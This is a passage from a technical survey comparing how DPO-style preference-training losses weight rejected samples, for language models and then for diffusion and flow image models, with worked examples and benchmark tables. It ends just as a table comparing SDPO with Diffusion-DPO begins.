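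The smaller rejected weight may not have mattered here because standard DPO did little damage. Both samples in each mathematics pair came from Baichuan2-33B itself, and standard DPO lowered the average log-probability per token by less than 0.003 for the chosen solutions and by 0.004 for the rejected ones. Pairs with samples from different sources would have been a harder test. When the rejected solutions came from a weaker Qwen model, their log-probability fell by 0.31 per token and the score on SuperCLUE-Math dropped to 74.8%. When the chosen solutions came from the dataset instead, the score dropped to 72.2%. A smaller rejected weight might have helped in the first case, where DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected solutions so much.

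KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, also has two weights, but it applies them to single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, not to the two responses in a pair. One weight multiplies the loss on every desirable example and the other the loss on every undesirable one. If a dataset has four undesirable examples for each desirable one, making the desirable weight four times as large gives the two groups equal influence. *GAW-PO* used KTO as a baseline by splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. The resulting dataset was balanced, so the paper set both weights to 1. KTO then averaged 40.29 across 11 benchmarks, slightly below standard DPO's 41.02, but this comparison did not test unequal weights.

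### Weighting the tokens of the rejected sample

A single factor shrinks the penalty on every part of the rejected response, including the mistake that made it worse. *GAW-PO* shrinks it most for tokens whose gradients agree with the chosen response. The method has six steps:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to the frozen starting model and use them only to measure gradients. Measuring them over all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
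2. For each pair, add up the gradients of the chosen tokens to get the direction that favours the chosen response. Divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate the sum.
3. Average these directions over the whole dataset.
4. Take the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with its own pair's direction, and with the average direction. The larger of the two is the token's score, s_t.
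5. Give the token a weight of w_t = σ( −s_t / M ), where M is the largest absolute score in that response.
6. Run DPO on the full model, multiplying each rejected token's log-ratio by w_t. The chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

The weights stay fixed during training, although the gradients used to compute them change. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. Developers can reuse the weights, so the extra computation matters less over many runs.

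In one example, a rejected answer to a chemistry question calls two oxides "strongly basic" and then adds "acidic" in brackets. Only one of the oxides is acidic. The method gives "acidic" a low weight where it is right and a high weight where it is wrong, so it isn't just matching words against the chosen answer.

Every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because s_t/M always lies between −1 and 1. Even a token that agrees strongly with the chosen response keeps more than a quarter of its usual penalty, while one that conflicts strongly keeps less than three quarters. A token with no overlap gets a weight of 0.5. The average weight in practice was 0.489, so the method roughly halves the total penalty and redistributes the rest among the tokens.

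For example, the redistribution might apply to a rejected response of three tokens whose overlaps with the chosen response are 4, 1 and −2. The drag on the chosen sample is the sum of each token's overlap times its weight.

| Weighting | Weights | Drag on the chosen sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |
| Uniform, same average as selective | 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Selective | 0.27, 0.44, 0.62 | 0.27 |

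The uniform and selective weights add up to the same total, but the selective ones leave only a fifth of the drag. This is the case for choosing tokens instead of just lowering f. (The example assumes that the measured overlap is exact. GAW-PO's is an estimate, because it uses only the extra parameters and rescales the chosen tokens.)

### How much to penalise and what to penalise

*GAW-PO* tested the method on Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, using 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. At β = 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 against 41.02 for standard DPO, and it scored higher on eight of the benchmarks.

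Much of the 0.97-point gain may come from the learning rate, which was 1 × 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for standard DPO. When both used the higher rate, they performed similarly at the larger values of β.

The difference became large when β was small. Standard DPO did best at around β = 0.02, got sharply worse below that, and lost almost all its performance at β = 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at β = 0.002. That score also beat the best standard DPO run in the sweep, which is a better comparison than the failed run at β = 0.002.

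The collapse makes sense given the small β. At β = 0.002, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 1,000 between the log-ratios, so σ(−margin) stays near 0.5 for most pairs and the push away from the rejected sample barely weakens. These runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the small β did little to shrink the steps. Each step is therefore roughly proportional to g⁺ − g⁻ throughout training. When the weight on the rejected sample averages 0.489, each step is closer to supervised learning on the chosen response plus a push about half as strong away from the rejected one.

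Two control runs at β = 0.002 tested whether the selection of tokens matters, or only the weaker push. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights. The other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1. In the table, BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench test coding, MATH consists of competition problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

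| Benchmark | Starting model | GAW-PO, β = 0.1 | GAW-PO, β = 0.002 | Uniform, β = 0.002 | Random, β = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 44.40 | 49.81 | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| HumanEval+ | 68.84 | 73.52 | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.30 | 24.78 | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| MATH | 67.70 | 70.35 | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| GPQA | 31.47 | 29.76 | 35.04 | 34.75 | 34.82 |
| MMLU | 66.75 | 67.92 | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
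| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 41.99 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

The uniform weight recovered much of the stability. It averaged 45.73 in a setting where standard DPO lost almost all its performance, without using any information about which tokens caused the problem. The size of the penalty therefore mainly determines whether the model collapses under such aggressive training.

The selective weights added another 2.09 points, so the choice of what to penalise also matters, but less. The gains were in coding, reasoning and general knowledge, with no clear difference on the mathematics benchmarks. Without HumanEval+, the overall gain falls from 2.09 points to 1.00.

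There is also reason to doubt the HumanEval+ result. *GAW-PO* also tested replacing the single average direction with several by sorting the chosen gradients into groups. With four or eight groups, the HumanEval+ score stayed at about 75.6. With two, it fell to 63.0, nearly the same as with the uniform weight, although the penalties were still selective. Something other than the quality of the selection seems to move this score between two levels. On the other ten benchmarks, the two-group version was still 0.89 points better than the uniform weight, so this smaller gain looks more reliable.

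The random control is harder to interpret because its weights ranged from 0 to 1, much more widely than GAW-PO's, so some tokens kept nearly the full penalty of standard DPO. It did worse than the uniform weight, which suggests that an uneven penalty does harm unless the right tokens get the larger share, but the wider range may also explain the result. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights among the tokens would have been a better test because it would have kept the range the same.

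Neither control sets the rejected weight to zero, so we can't tell how much of the improvement at β = 0.002 came from the chosen responses and how much from the rejected ones. The uniform weight of 0.489 was the average of the learned weights, and *GAW-PO* did not tune it. A better uniform weight, perhaps 0.3 or 0.7, could close some of the remaining gap.

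## Losses that adjust the balance during training

A fixed rejected weight keeps the same balance throughout training, although the model's probabilities for the two samples change a lot. Early on, the rejected sample may be something the model would often write, so lowering its probability corrects a real fault. Once the model almost never produces it, lowering its probability further hardly changes what the model writes, but can still make the chosen sample less likely. The squeeze of probability towards the model's most likely outputs also tends to get stronger as the rejected sample becomes less likely.

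DPO's factor s = σ(−margin) protects only weakly, because at β = 0.1 it stays large until the gap between the two log-ratios is very wide. It also multiplies both pushes, so the upward push on the chosen sample weakens at the same rate as the downward push on the rejected one.

Several losses change the balance between chosen and rejected samples during training. We can compare them by their rejected weight, which is the coefficient on the rejected gradient divided by the coefficient on the chosen gradient at a given step. In standard DPO, the rejected weight is always 1.

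### Holding up the chosen sample

An early remedy adds the supervised term −α log π(y⁺ | x) to the DPO loss. The rejected weight becomes

βs / (βs + α)

and it falls as s shrinks. Cho and colleagues, who calculated that the supervised push on the chosen sample is at least ten times the DPO push at β = 0.1 and α = 1, argue that such dominance encourages overfitting and moves the model away from the reference.

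This calculation applies when the supervised term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a version that divides this sum by the length of the chosen sample. For a 200-token sample with α = 1, the coefficient is 0.005 instead of 1. The last two columns show the supervised push as a multiple of the DPO push.

| Margin | DPO push on the chosen sample | Supervised term summed | Supervised term divided by 200 |
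|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 84 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 1,494 | 7.5 |

The divided version starts out close to standard DPO, and the supervised term dominates only when the margin exceeds about 3. So the training methods in two papers that both report α = 1 may be very different.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 on the supervised term and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the supervised loss before weighting must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too small for the sum over a whole response, so the loss was probably averaged. With a coefficient of 0.03, the supervised term would start at about 6% of the DPO loss.

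The evidence on whether the term helps is mixed. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used it to train a model on reasoning problems over several rounds, and accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. Without the term, the chosen solutions became less likely during DPO. Supervised training alone made the rejected solutions almost as likely as the chosen ones, while the combined loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes a family of language models, gives the term a coefficient of 0.2 and calls it crucial.

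*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found instead that adding the term lowered performance, even though it made the chosen solutions more probable, as intended. At step 200 of the third round, the log-probability of the chosen solutions was −126 with the term and −166 without it. For the rejected solutions it was −222 with the term and −350 without it, so the term roughly halved the gap between chosen and rejected. Perhaps a wider gap improved performance more than likelier chosen solutions did.

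*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the supervised term as a constraint that keeps the average log-probability of the chosen samples above some floor while training minimises the DPO loss. Under this interpretation, α sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. But a fixed α applies that penalty all the time, even when the average log-probability is well above any floor the developer had in mind.

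DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, charges it only when the chosen sample falls below its reference probability. The loss is

−log σ( β[Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ·max(0, −Δ⁺)] )

When the chosen sample's probability is above its reference probability, this loss is standard DPO. Below it, the coefficient on the chosen gradient jumps from 1 to 1 + λ, so the rejected weight drops to 1/(1 + λ) relative to the chosen weight. Cho and colleagues used λ = 5, which gives a relative weight of 0.17. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) used λ = 50 in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, which gives 0.02. Both groups say they took their value from Pal and colleagues.

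The earlier pair of gradients, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, illustrates the switch. When the chosen sample is above its reference probability, each step changes its log-probability by 4 − 5 = −1. When it is below, with λ = 5, each step changes it by 6 × 4 − 5 = +19. The chosen sample therefore stays near its reference probability, with one corrective step for every 19 ordinary ones. Over that cycle the chosen coefficient averages 1.25, so the average rejected weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8, the upper end of the range of weights that separates the pair. As long as the gradients and s stay roughly constant, nobody has to measure the overlap, because DPO-Positive settles on average at the largest weight that doesn't lower the chosen sample's probability.

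The same example shows its weakness, since the chosen log-ratio hovers instead of rising. Cho and colleagues also correctly object that the loss can still approach zero if only the rejected log-ratio keeps falling. At λ = 5, however, the rejected log-ratio has to fall more than six times as far as the chosen one before the loss improves on its starting value.

A newer method, N-DPO, protects the pair as a whole. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add the penalty

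λ( log [ (p⁺ + p⁻) / (p⁺_ref + p⁻_ref) ] )²

where p is a response's probability per token, averaged geometrically. If the total falls, the penalty pushes both samples up, and for responses of equal length the likelier one gets the larger push. If the total rises, it pushes both down. The aim is to stop probability from leaking to responses outside the pair. However, p is not the probability of the response. A 200-token response with p = 0.5 has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so keeping the sum of two such averages constant says little about how much probability is left for everything else.

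Another reason the method may work is that the penalty's gradient is largest on unlikely tokens, and a few of these caused much of the displacement. When Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, the log-ratios of most tokens stayed between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. They report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks for that model. N-DPO also divides the log-probabilities in the DPO loss by length, which could account for some of the gain.

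### Letting go of the rejected sample

The methods so far strengthen the push on the chosen sample. MinorDPO, from Xie and colleagues, weakens the push on the rejected one:

−log σ( β[Δ⁺ − max(0, Δ⁻)] )

The rejected sample's weight is 0 when its probability is at or below its reference probability, and 1 when it is above. The sample starts at its reference probability, so the first update trains on the chosen sample alone. If the chosen and rejected samples overlap, this update also raises the rejected sample's probability, and the loss starts to penalise it.

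On the same pair of gradients, the rejected log-probability rises by 5 per step with the penalty off and falls by 4 with it on. It stays level if there are five steps with the penalty for every four without. The average weight is then 5/9, or 0.56, which is the lower end of the range that separates the pair. MinorDPO holds the rejected sample still and lets the chosen one rise, whereas DPO-Positive holds the chosen sample still and lets the rejected one fall.

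Xie and colleagues justify the cut-off by the KL penalty in the original reinforcement learning objective, which keeps the model close to the reference on rejected samples as well as chosen ones. But the optimal model under that objective can still make bad responses less likely than the reference does. At β = 0.1, if two responses differ in reward by 1, the optimal model separates their log-ratios by 10, and most of this gap may have to come from lowering the probability of the worse response. MinorDPO's loss does not decrease when the model pushes a rejected response below its reference probability. The cut-off is better understood as a safeguard against damage, though with it the model may learn too little from the rejected samples. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a higher learning rate.

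Xie and colleagues tested MinorDPO on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with pairs of very similar mathematics solutions, which should overlap a lot. Standard DPO did worst on GSM8K at every setting. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β of 0.02 or 0.04, the model trained with it repeated tokens so badly that they did not score it. MinorDPO had the best result at both learning rates. DPO-Positive also worked at the higher rate, except at β = 0.02, where the model sometimes repeated tokens and its score dropped sharply. These results clearly show that standard DPO is fragile on such data, but they are less informative about whether MinorDPO beats a carefully chosen rejected weight, which they did not try.

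Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the sudden cut-off with a gradual one. In place of the rejected sample's probability, it uses a mixture of the trained model and the reference model:

π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ·π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)·π_ref(y⁻ | x)

The mixture can never fall below (1 − λ)·π_ref, however unlikely the rejected sample becomes, so there is a limit to what the loss can gain from it. With r⁻ for the rejected sample's probability divided by its reference probability, the loss is

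−log σ( β[Δ⁺ − log(λr⁻ + 1 − λ)] )

and the rejected weight is

λr⁻ / (λr⁻ + 1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, this weight starts at 0.5, falls to 0.09 when the rejected sample has a tenth of its reference probability, and rises towards 1 if the sample becomes more likely. The weight falls quickly for long responses. A drop of 0.025 in each token's log-probability adds up to 5 over 200 tokens, which leaves a weight of less than 0.01. At the same λ, the rejected term is log(1 + e^Δ⁻) − log 2, a standard smooth version of max(0, Δ⁻), so Bounded-DPO closely resembles a smoothed MinorDPO.

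The bound on the rejected term also protects the chosen sample. If the pair's loss is no higher than at the start, the quantity inside σ is at least zero, so

Δ⁺ ≥ log(λr⁻ + 1 − λ) ≥ log(1 − λ)

and the chosen sample keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half at λ = 0.5. Cho and colleagues prove this for a single pair, assuming that the loss falls at every step. With many pairs, the loss on one can rise while the average falls. Because −log σ is a convex function, the argument still works for the average: if the average loss is no higher than at the start, the average chosen log-ratio is at least log(1 − λ), or −0.69. Individual chosen samples can fall further. (For MinorDPO the same reasoning gives a floor of zero, so on average the chosen samples don't fall at all.)

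Cho and colleagues trained a small, randomly initialised network on a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, to see where probability goes. For each prompt, training used one preference pair and left out the other two responses. Standard DPO and DPO-Positive lowered the probability of the rejected responses, but left probability on some of the unseen ones or moved it there. On one prompt, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability almost exactly at its starting value, as the hovering argument predicts. Bounded-DPO and DPO with a supervised term moved probability to the chosen responses.

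The supervised term looked worse in a second test, in which the researchers trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The term drove the probability of chosen responses towards 1, and the model's divergence from the reference reached 347, close to standard DPO's 372. DPO-Positive reached 240 and Bounded-DPO 177. When the researchers asked the models to solve X² + 3 = 12 for X, the model trained with the supervised term wrote an endless string of fractions. The Bounded-DPO model answered 3 or −3, although one of its steps was wrong. A hundred epochs is an extreme test, and α = 1 weights the supervised term heavily if that term is a sum over tokens.

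Ordinary training runs gave smaller differences. The first two columns show average accuracy on IFEval and the last shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| MinorDPO | 26.05 | – | – |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

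Bounded-DPO came first everywhere, but only by 0.7 to 0.9 points over the next best method in the table, and each figure comes from a single run. Cho and colleagues picked the best learning rate and number of epochs for each loss. They fixed α at 1 and DPO-Positive's λ at 5 without tuning either, but they tried several values of Bounded-DPO's λ on the same two benchmarks and found that 0.5 was the best. Bounded-DPO's lead over standard DPO is more convincing because it held at every λ they tried.

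### Weakening the push on unlikely samples

MinorDPO and Bounded-DPO measure how far the rejected sample has moved since the start. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, looks at how likely the sample is now. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate

g = σ( 50(p⁻ − τ) )

where p⁻ is the rejected response's average probability per token, again a geometric mean, and τ is 0.10. The gate is 0.5 when p⁻ equals τ, close to 1 when p⁻ is 0.2, and 0.007 when p⁻ is almost zero. Training treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient, so g is simply the rejected weight at that step.

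A second version of the gate uses the least likely tokens, setting p⁻ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement, which is a reason to focus on the least likely ones. With these settings, however, the gate can't go below 0.44, so even an extremely unlikely response gets almost half the usual push.

The gate reduces the drag on the chosen sample. It also slows the growth of the margin, so s shrinks more slowly and the chosen sample's upward push lasts longer. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M runs on Anthropic's conversations, the average of βs fell by 43.5% during the measured part of training under standard DPO, but by about 25% with either gate.

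The next table shows how log-probabilities changed in those runs. IPO is a variant of DPO that moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value, here 5. Cal-DPO adds a penalty that pulls the chosen log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one towards −5.

| Loss | Chosen samples | Unrelated text | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
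| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

Gate-DPO turned a large fall in the likelihood of the chosen samples into a small rise and nearly stopped the damage to unrelated text. The chosen samples also became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, though LLaMA-7B left little to correct, since the changes under standard DPO were only −0.06 and +1.13 on the two datasets.

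Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate. Neither Cal-DPO nor the gated loss keeps rewarding the model for an ever wider gap, which may matter more than the exact signal used to stop the reward. The size of the recovery is also uncertain. In their study of the threshold τ, Mouiche and Bahi used the same model and amount of training as in their main experiments, yet standard DPO lowered the chosen samples by only 4.84, and the default gates raised them by 3.50 and 3.93. The direction agrees with the main results, but they don't explain the difference in size.

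There is very little evidence that the text improved. Two judge models compared responses to 30 prompts and decided which was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons. Mouiche and Bahi say they ran each comparison twice, but 60 two-way decisions can't produce a rate of 52.0%, so it's unclear what these figures count. When asked to describe the sea, the standard DPO model repeated "flat" more than 50 times and won because the gated model wrote about 3D modelling software.

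Because the gate uses absolute probability, it can also reduce the weight of a rejected response that had a low p⁻ before training simply because its style is unusual, even if the model has learned nothing from it yet. A fluent rejected response full of common words, meanwhile, keeps its full weight long after its log-ratio has dropped.

### Raising the chosen weight as the pair separates

*AdaDPO*, by Chen and colleagues, leaves b at 1 and sets a separately for each pair:

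a = exp( Δ⁺/|y⁺| − Δ⁻/|y⁻| ), with a maximum of 2

where |y| is the number of tokens. The idea comes from the argument that DPO's derivative with respect to the rejected sample's probability is too large, which does not carry over to the parameter gradient. The weights may still be useful, because they lower b/a from 1 to as little as 0.5 as the pair separates, and that reduces the drag on the chosen sample whatever the original reason.

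How far these losses shift the balance depends on β. For two responses of 200 tokens at β = 0.1, a gap of 20 between the log-ratios brings the margin to about 2. The gap is only 0.1 per token, so a is 1.11 and the rejected weight is still 0.90. At β = 0.01, a similar margin requires a gap of around 200, or 1 per token, and a reaches its ceiling. AdaDPO also raises the overall scale. With a = 2 and b = 1, the loss is the same as one with a rejected weight of 0.5 and twice the β.

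When the rejected sample gains on the chosen one, *a* drops below 1 and the rejected weight rises above 1. The loss then supports the chosen sample less on exactly the pairs the model is getting wrong. The effect is small with the per-token formula. Without the division by length, a gap of −20 would reduce *a* to almost zero and leave only the push on the rejected sample.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. This is a more thorough comparison with standard DPO than in most of these papers. The table shows the best run on each benchmark.

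| Benchmark | Standard DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 |

AdaDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than standard DPO in 13 of the 16 settings, but a higher raw win rate in only 9. Its responses were usually shorter, so the length correction explains part of its advantage. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical queries, standard DPO was slightly ahead, but the confidence intervals overlapped. AdaDPO's gain was therefore modest and limited to one benchmark, and the tests used only one model and one dataset.

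At β = 0.01, AdaDPO's length-controlled win rate fell as the ceiling rose, from 44.2% with a ceiling of 2 to 40.5% with 2.5, 38.4% with 5 and 34.9% with 10. Chen and colleagues describe performance as robust between 1.5 and 2.5, but the drop from 2 to 2.5 is about twice AdaDPO's best gain over standard DPO. If the method worked by equalising the derivatives, a higher ceiling should help, because it lets the weights bring them closer to equality. The method seems to work instead because the ceiling keeps the rejected weight at 0.5 or above.

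### Where the methods agree

The next table compares each method's rejected weight in four situations, using the pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. It treats each response as a single token and uses β = 0.1, α = 1 with the supervised term summed, λ = 5 for DPO-Positive and λ = 0.5 for Bounded-DPO. The column headings give the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected samples.

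| Loss | Start (0.40, 0.10) | Separating (0.50, 0.05) | Both falling (0.20, 0.01) | Wrong way (0.30, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with supervised term | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| DPO-Positive | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MinorDPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| AdaDPO | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.67 |

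All six alternatives give the rejected sample less weight than standard DPO when both samples are falling. The weights differ most for a pair that is moving the wrong way, ranging from 0.05 to 2.67. In SquareDPO, by contrast, the push on a falling rejected sample first grows, and then the whole loss levels off.

Most of these losses reduce the pressure on the rejected sample as training goes on, and some evidence suggests that this could have a drawback. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the rejected term pushes the model towards DPO's final responses late in training, in both Qwen3-1.7B and Pythia-2.8B. They suggest that this push may help the model generalise beyond its training prompts. If so, a loss that turns the term off early could appear to work well on the training data but generalise less well to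 new prompts.

None of these methods has been compared with a well-tuned fixed weight. Cho and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did not compare their methods with DPO-Shift, and Chen and colleagues compared AdaDPO only with standard DPO. Mouiche and Bahi included DPO-Shift but reported no search over its factor. Their version behaved almost exactly like standard DPO, whereas Yang and colleagues had found large changes in chosen probability at a factor of 0.95. Mouiche and Bahi's factor may therefore have been very close to 1 for most of the run.

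The Gate-DPO experiments lack a control with a constant weight. The gate averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 during training, so one more run with the weight fixed at about 0.65 would show how much of the recovery depends on adjusting the weight for each pair.

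## Image, video and speech models trained by denoising

Most image and video models, and many speech models, generate by removing noise. Computing the exact probability of one of their outputs takes too much computation during training, so preference training instead compares how well the model denoises the chosen and rejected samples. It lowers the probability of a rejected sample by making the model's denoising prediction for that sample worse, and the error in that prediction has no upper limit.

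### From noise to preferences

To train a flow model on an image x₀, the developer draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network takes the mixture, t and the prompt as input and predicts the velocity ε − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes a few dozen small steps against the predicted velocity. Diffusion models mix image and noise in different proportions and often predict ε itself, but they work in much the same way.

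Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to these models in 2024 as Diffusion-DPO. An image's probability is a sum over every path from noise to that image, so they compare the trained and reference models on single steps of a path instead. Each step is a Gaussian with the same spread under both models, which reduces the log-ratio to a difference between squared errors. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to flow models. Training on one random step at a time minimises an upper bound on the loss for the whole path, because −log σ is convex.

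Let E be the denoising error on a sample and D = E − E_ref its change from the reference model. The loss is

−log σ( −β[D⁺ − D⁻] )

so −D takes the place of the log-ratio. As in text, only the difference counts. If the chosen error rises by 0.02 and the rejected error by 0.05, the loss improves although the model has become worse at denoising both.

### A prediction can always get worse

For text, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is bounded, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows in proportion to the error, without limit. If an error starts at 1 and each training step increases it by a tenth, it reaches about 13,800 after 100 steps. With the same step size of 0.1, 100 steps can lower a token's logit by at most 10.

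The noisiest steps show how this affects the chosen sample. At t = 1, if both samples use the same noise, the network receives identical inputs and must give one answer for both. That answer implies a clean image x̂ = ε − v, where v is the predicted velocity. With a weight of 1 on the chosen error and b on the rejected one, and without the sigmoid, the loss is

(x̂ − x⁺)² − b(x̂ − x⁻)²

For b below 1, this is lowest at

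x̂ = x⁺ + [b/(1 − b)](x⁺ − x⁻)

so the best prediction overshoots the chosen image, in the direction away from the rejected one. Take a single pixel with a brightness of 0.6 in the chosen image and 0.5 in the rejected one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Rejected weight b/a | Best predicted brightness | Error on chosen | Error on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
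| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1 or more | no minimum | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At a weight of 0.9, the prediction is brighter than white and both errors are large, but the gap between them is much wider than at a weight of 0. DPO's sigmoid factor shrinks the gradient only as this gap widens, and by then both predictions may be poor.

Han, Liao and colleagues prove in *FlowCPO* (2026) that this kind of loss can fall without limit if it has no sigmoid or reference model. They also tried several weights on the rejected samples with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, pairing the best and worst of the model's own images. GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt, and ImageReward is a model that predicts human preferences. Guidance is a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence.

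| Rejected weight | GenEval, guidance 1 | GenEval, guidance 3 | ImageReward, guidance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| 10 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

A small weight on rejected samples helped slightly, but weighting chosen and rejected samples equally did serious damage. The complete flow version of DPO also uses equal weights, yet it reached 0.81 on GenEval and 1.08 on ImageReward at guidance 3. The sigmoid and the reference model together therefore prevented most of the harm in this setting.

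Han and colleagues propose a loss that doesn't maximise any error. It trains a reflected version of the model, in which the model's recent change goes the opposite way, to fit the rejected sample. This moves the model itself away from the rejected sample, but towards a target at a finite distance. The method raised the GenEval score to 0.84, averaged over five runs. When other models had generated the pairs, however, training on chosen images alone did better on several measures. A weight of 10 on the rejected term still made training diverge, even though this loss can't fall below zero.

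### Scaling the rejected gradient

Training with the complete Diffusion-DPO loss can also fail. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), an early open image model, on human choices between pairs of images. The margin improved steadily, but the errors on both the chosen and rejected images rose, and the generated images became oversaturated and distorted. The pixel example suggests why, since if people tend to choose slightly more colourful images, a model that overshoots will exaggerate the colour.

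Their remedy, SDPO, multiplies the rejected gradient by a factor λ. Write G⁺ and G⁻ for the gradients of the two errors with respect to the model's parameters. As with text, a small step reduces the chosen error in proportion to ‖G⁺‖² − λ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩. If the overlap ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩ is zero or negative, any positive λ is therefore safe. If it is positive, the chosen error doesn't rise to first order as long as

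λ ≤ ‖G⁺‖² / ⟨G⁺, G⁻⟩

which is the upper end of the range of rejected weights that separates a pair.

Computing this limit exactly requires both full gradients, which made a training step 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients with respect to the network's output, g⁺ and g⁻, which are simply the predicted noise minus the true noise. The factor becomes

λ = (1 − μ)‖g⁺‖² / ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

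with a maximum of 1, and λ = 1 if the inner product is zero or negative. The margin inside the sigmoid stays unweighted. The safety setting μ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value weakens the rejected push.

If g⁺ = (2, 1) and g⁻ = (3, 1), the ratio is 5/7, or 0.71. At μ = 0.6 the factor is 0.29, and at μ = 0.9 it is 0.07.

The shortcut weakens the guarantee. Two output errors may overlap only slightly even when raising one through the shared parameters also raises the other a lot, so the rule protects the chosen sample only if μ leaves enough margin for this difference. Fu and colleagues show that, with suitable values of μ, the approximate factor stays close to the exact one during training and the final scores are almost the same.

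### What SDPO improved

The next table compares SDPO with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. HPS v2 is another model of human preferences, and DPG-Bench tests how well images follow detailed prompts. SDXL is a larger Stable Diffusion model than SD 1.5. Ovis-U1 is a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, and FLUX.1-dev is a 12-billion-parameter flow model.

| Model and measure | Original | Supervised, chosen images | Diffusion-DPO | With SDPO |
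|---|---|---|---|---|
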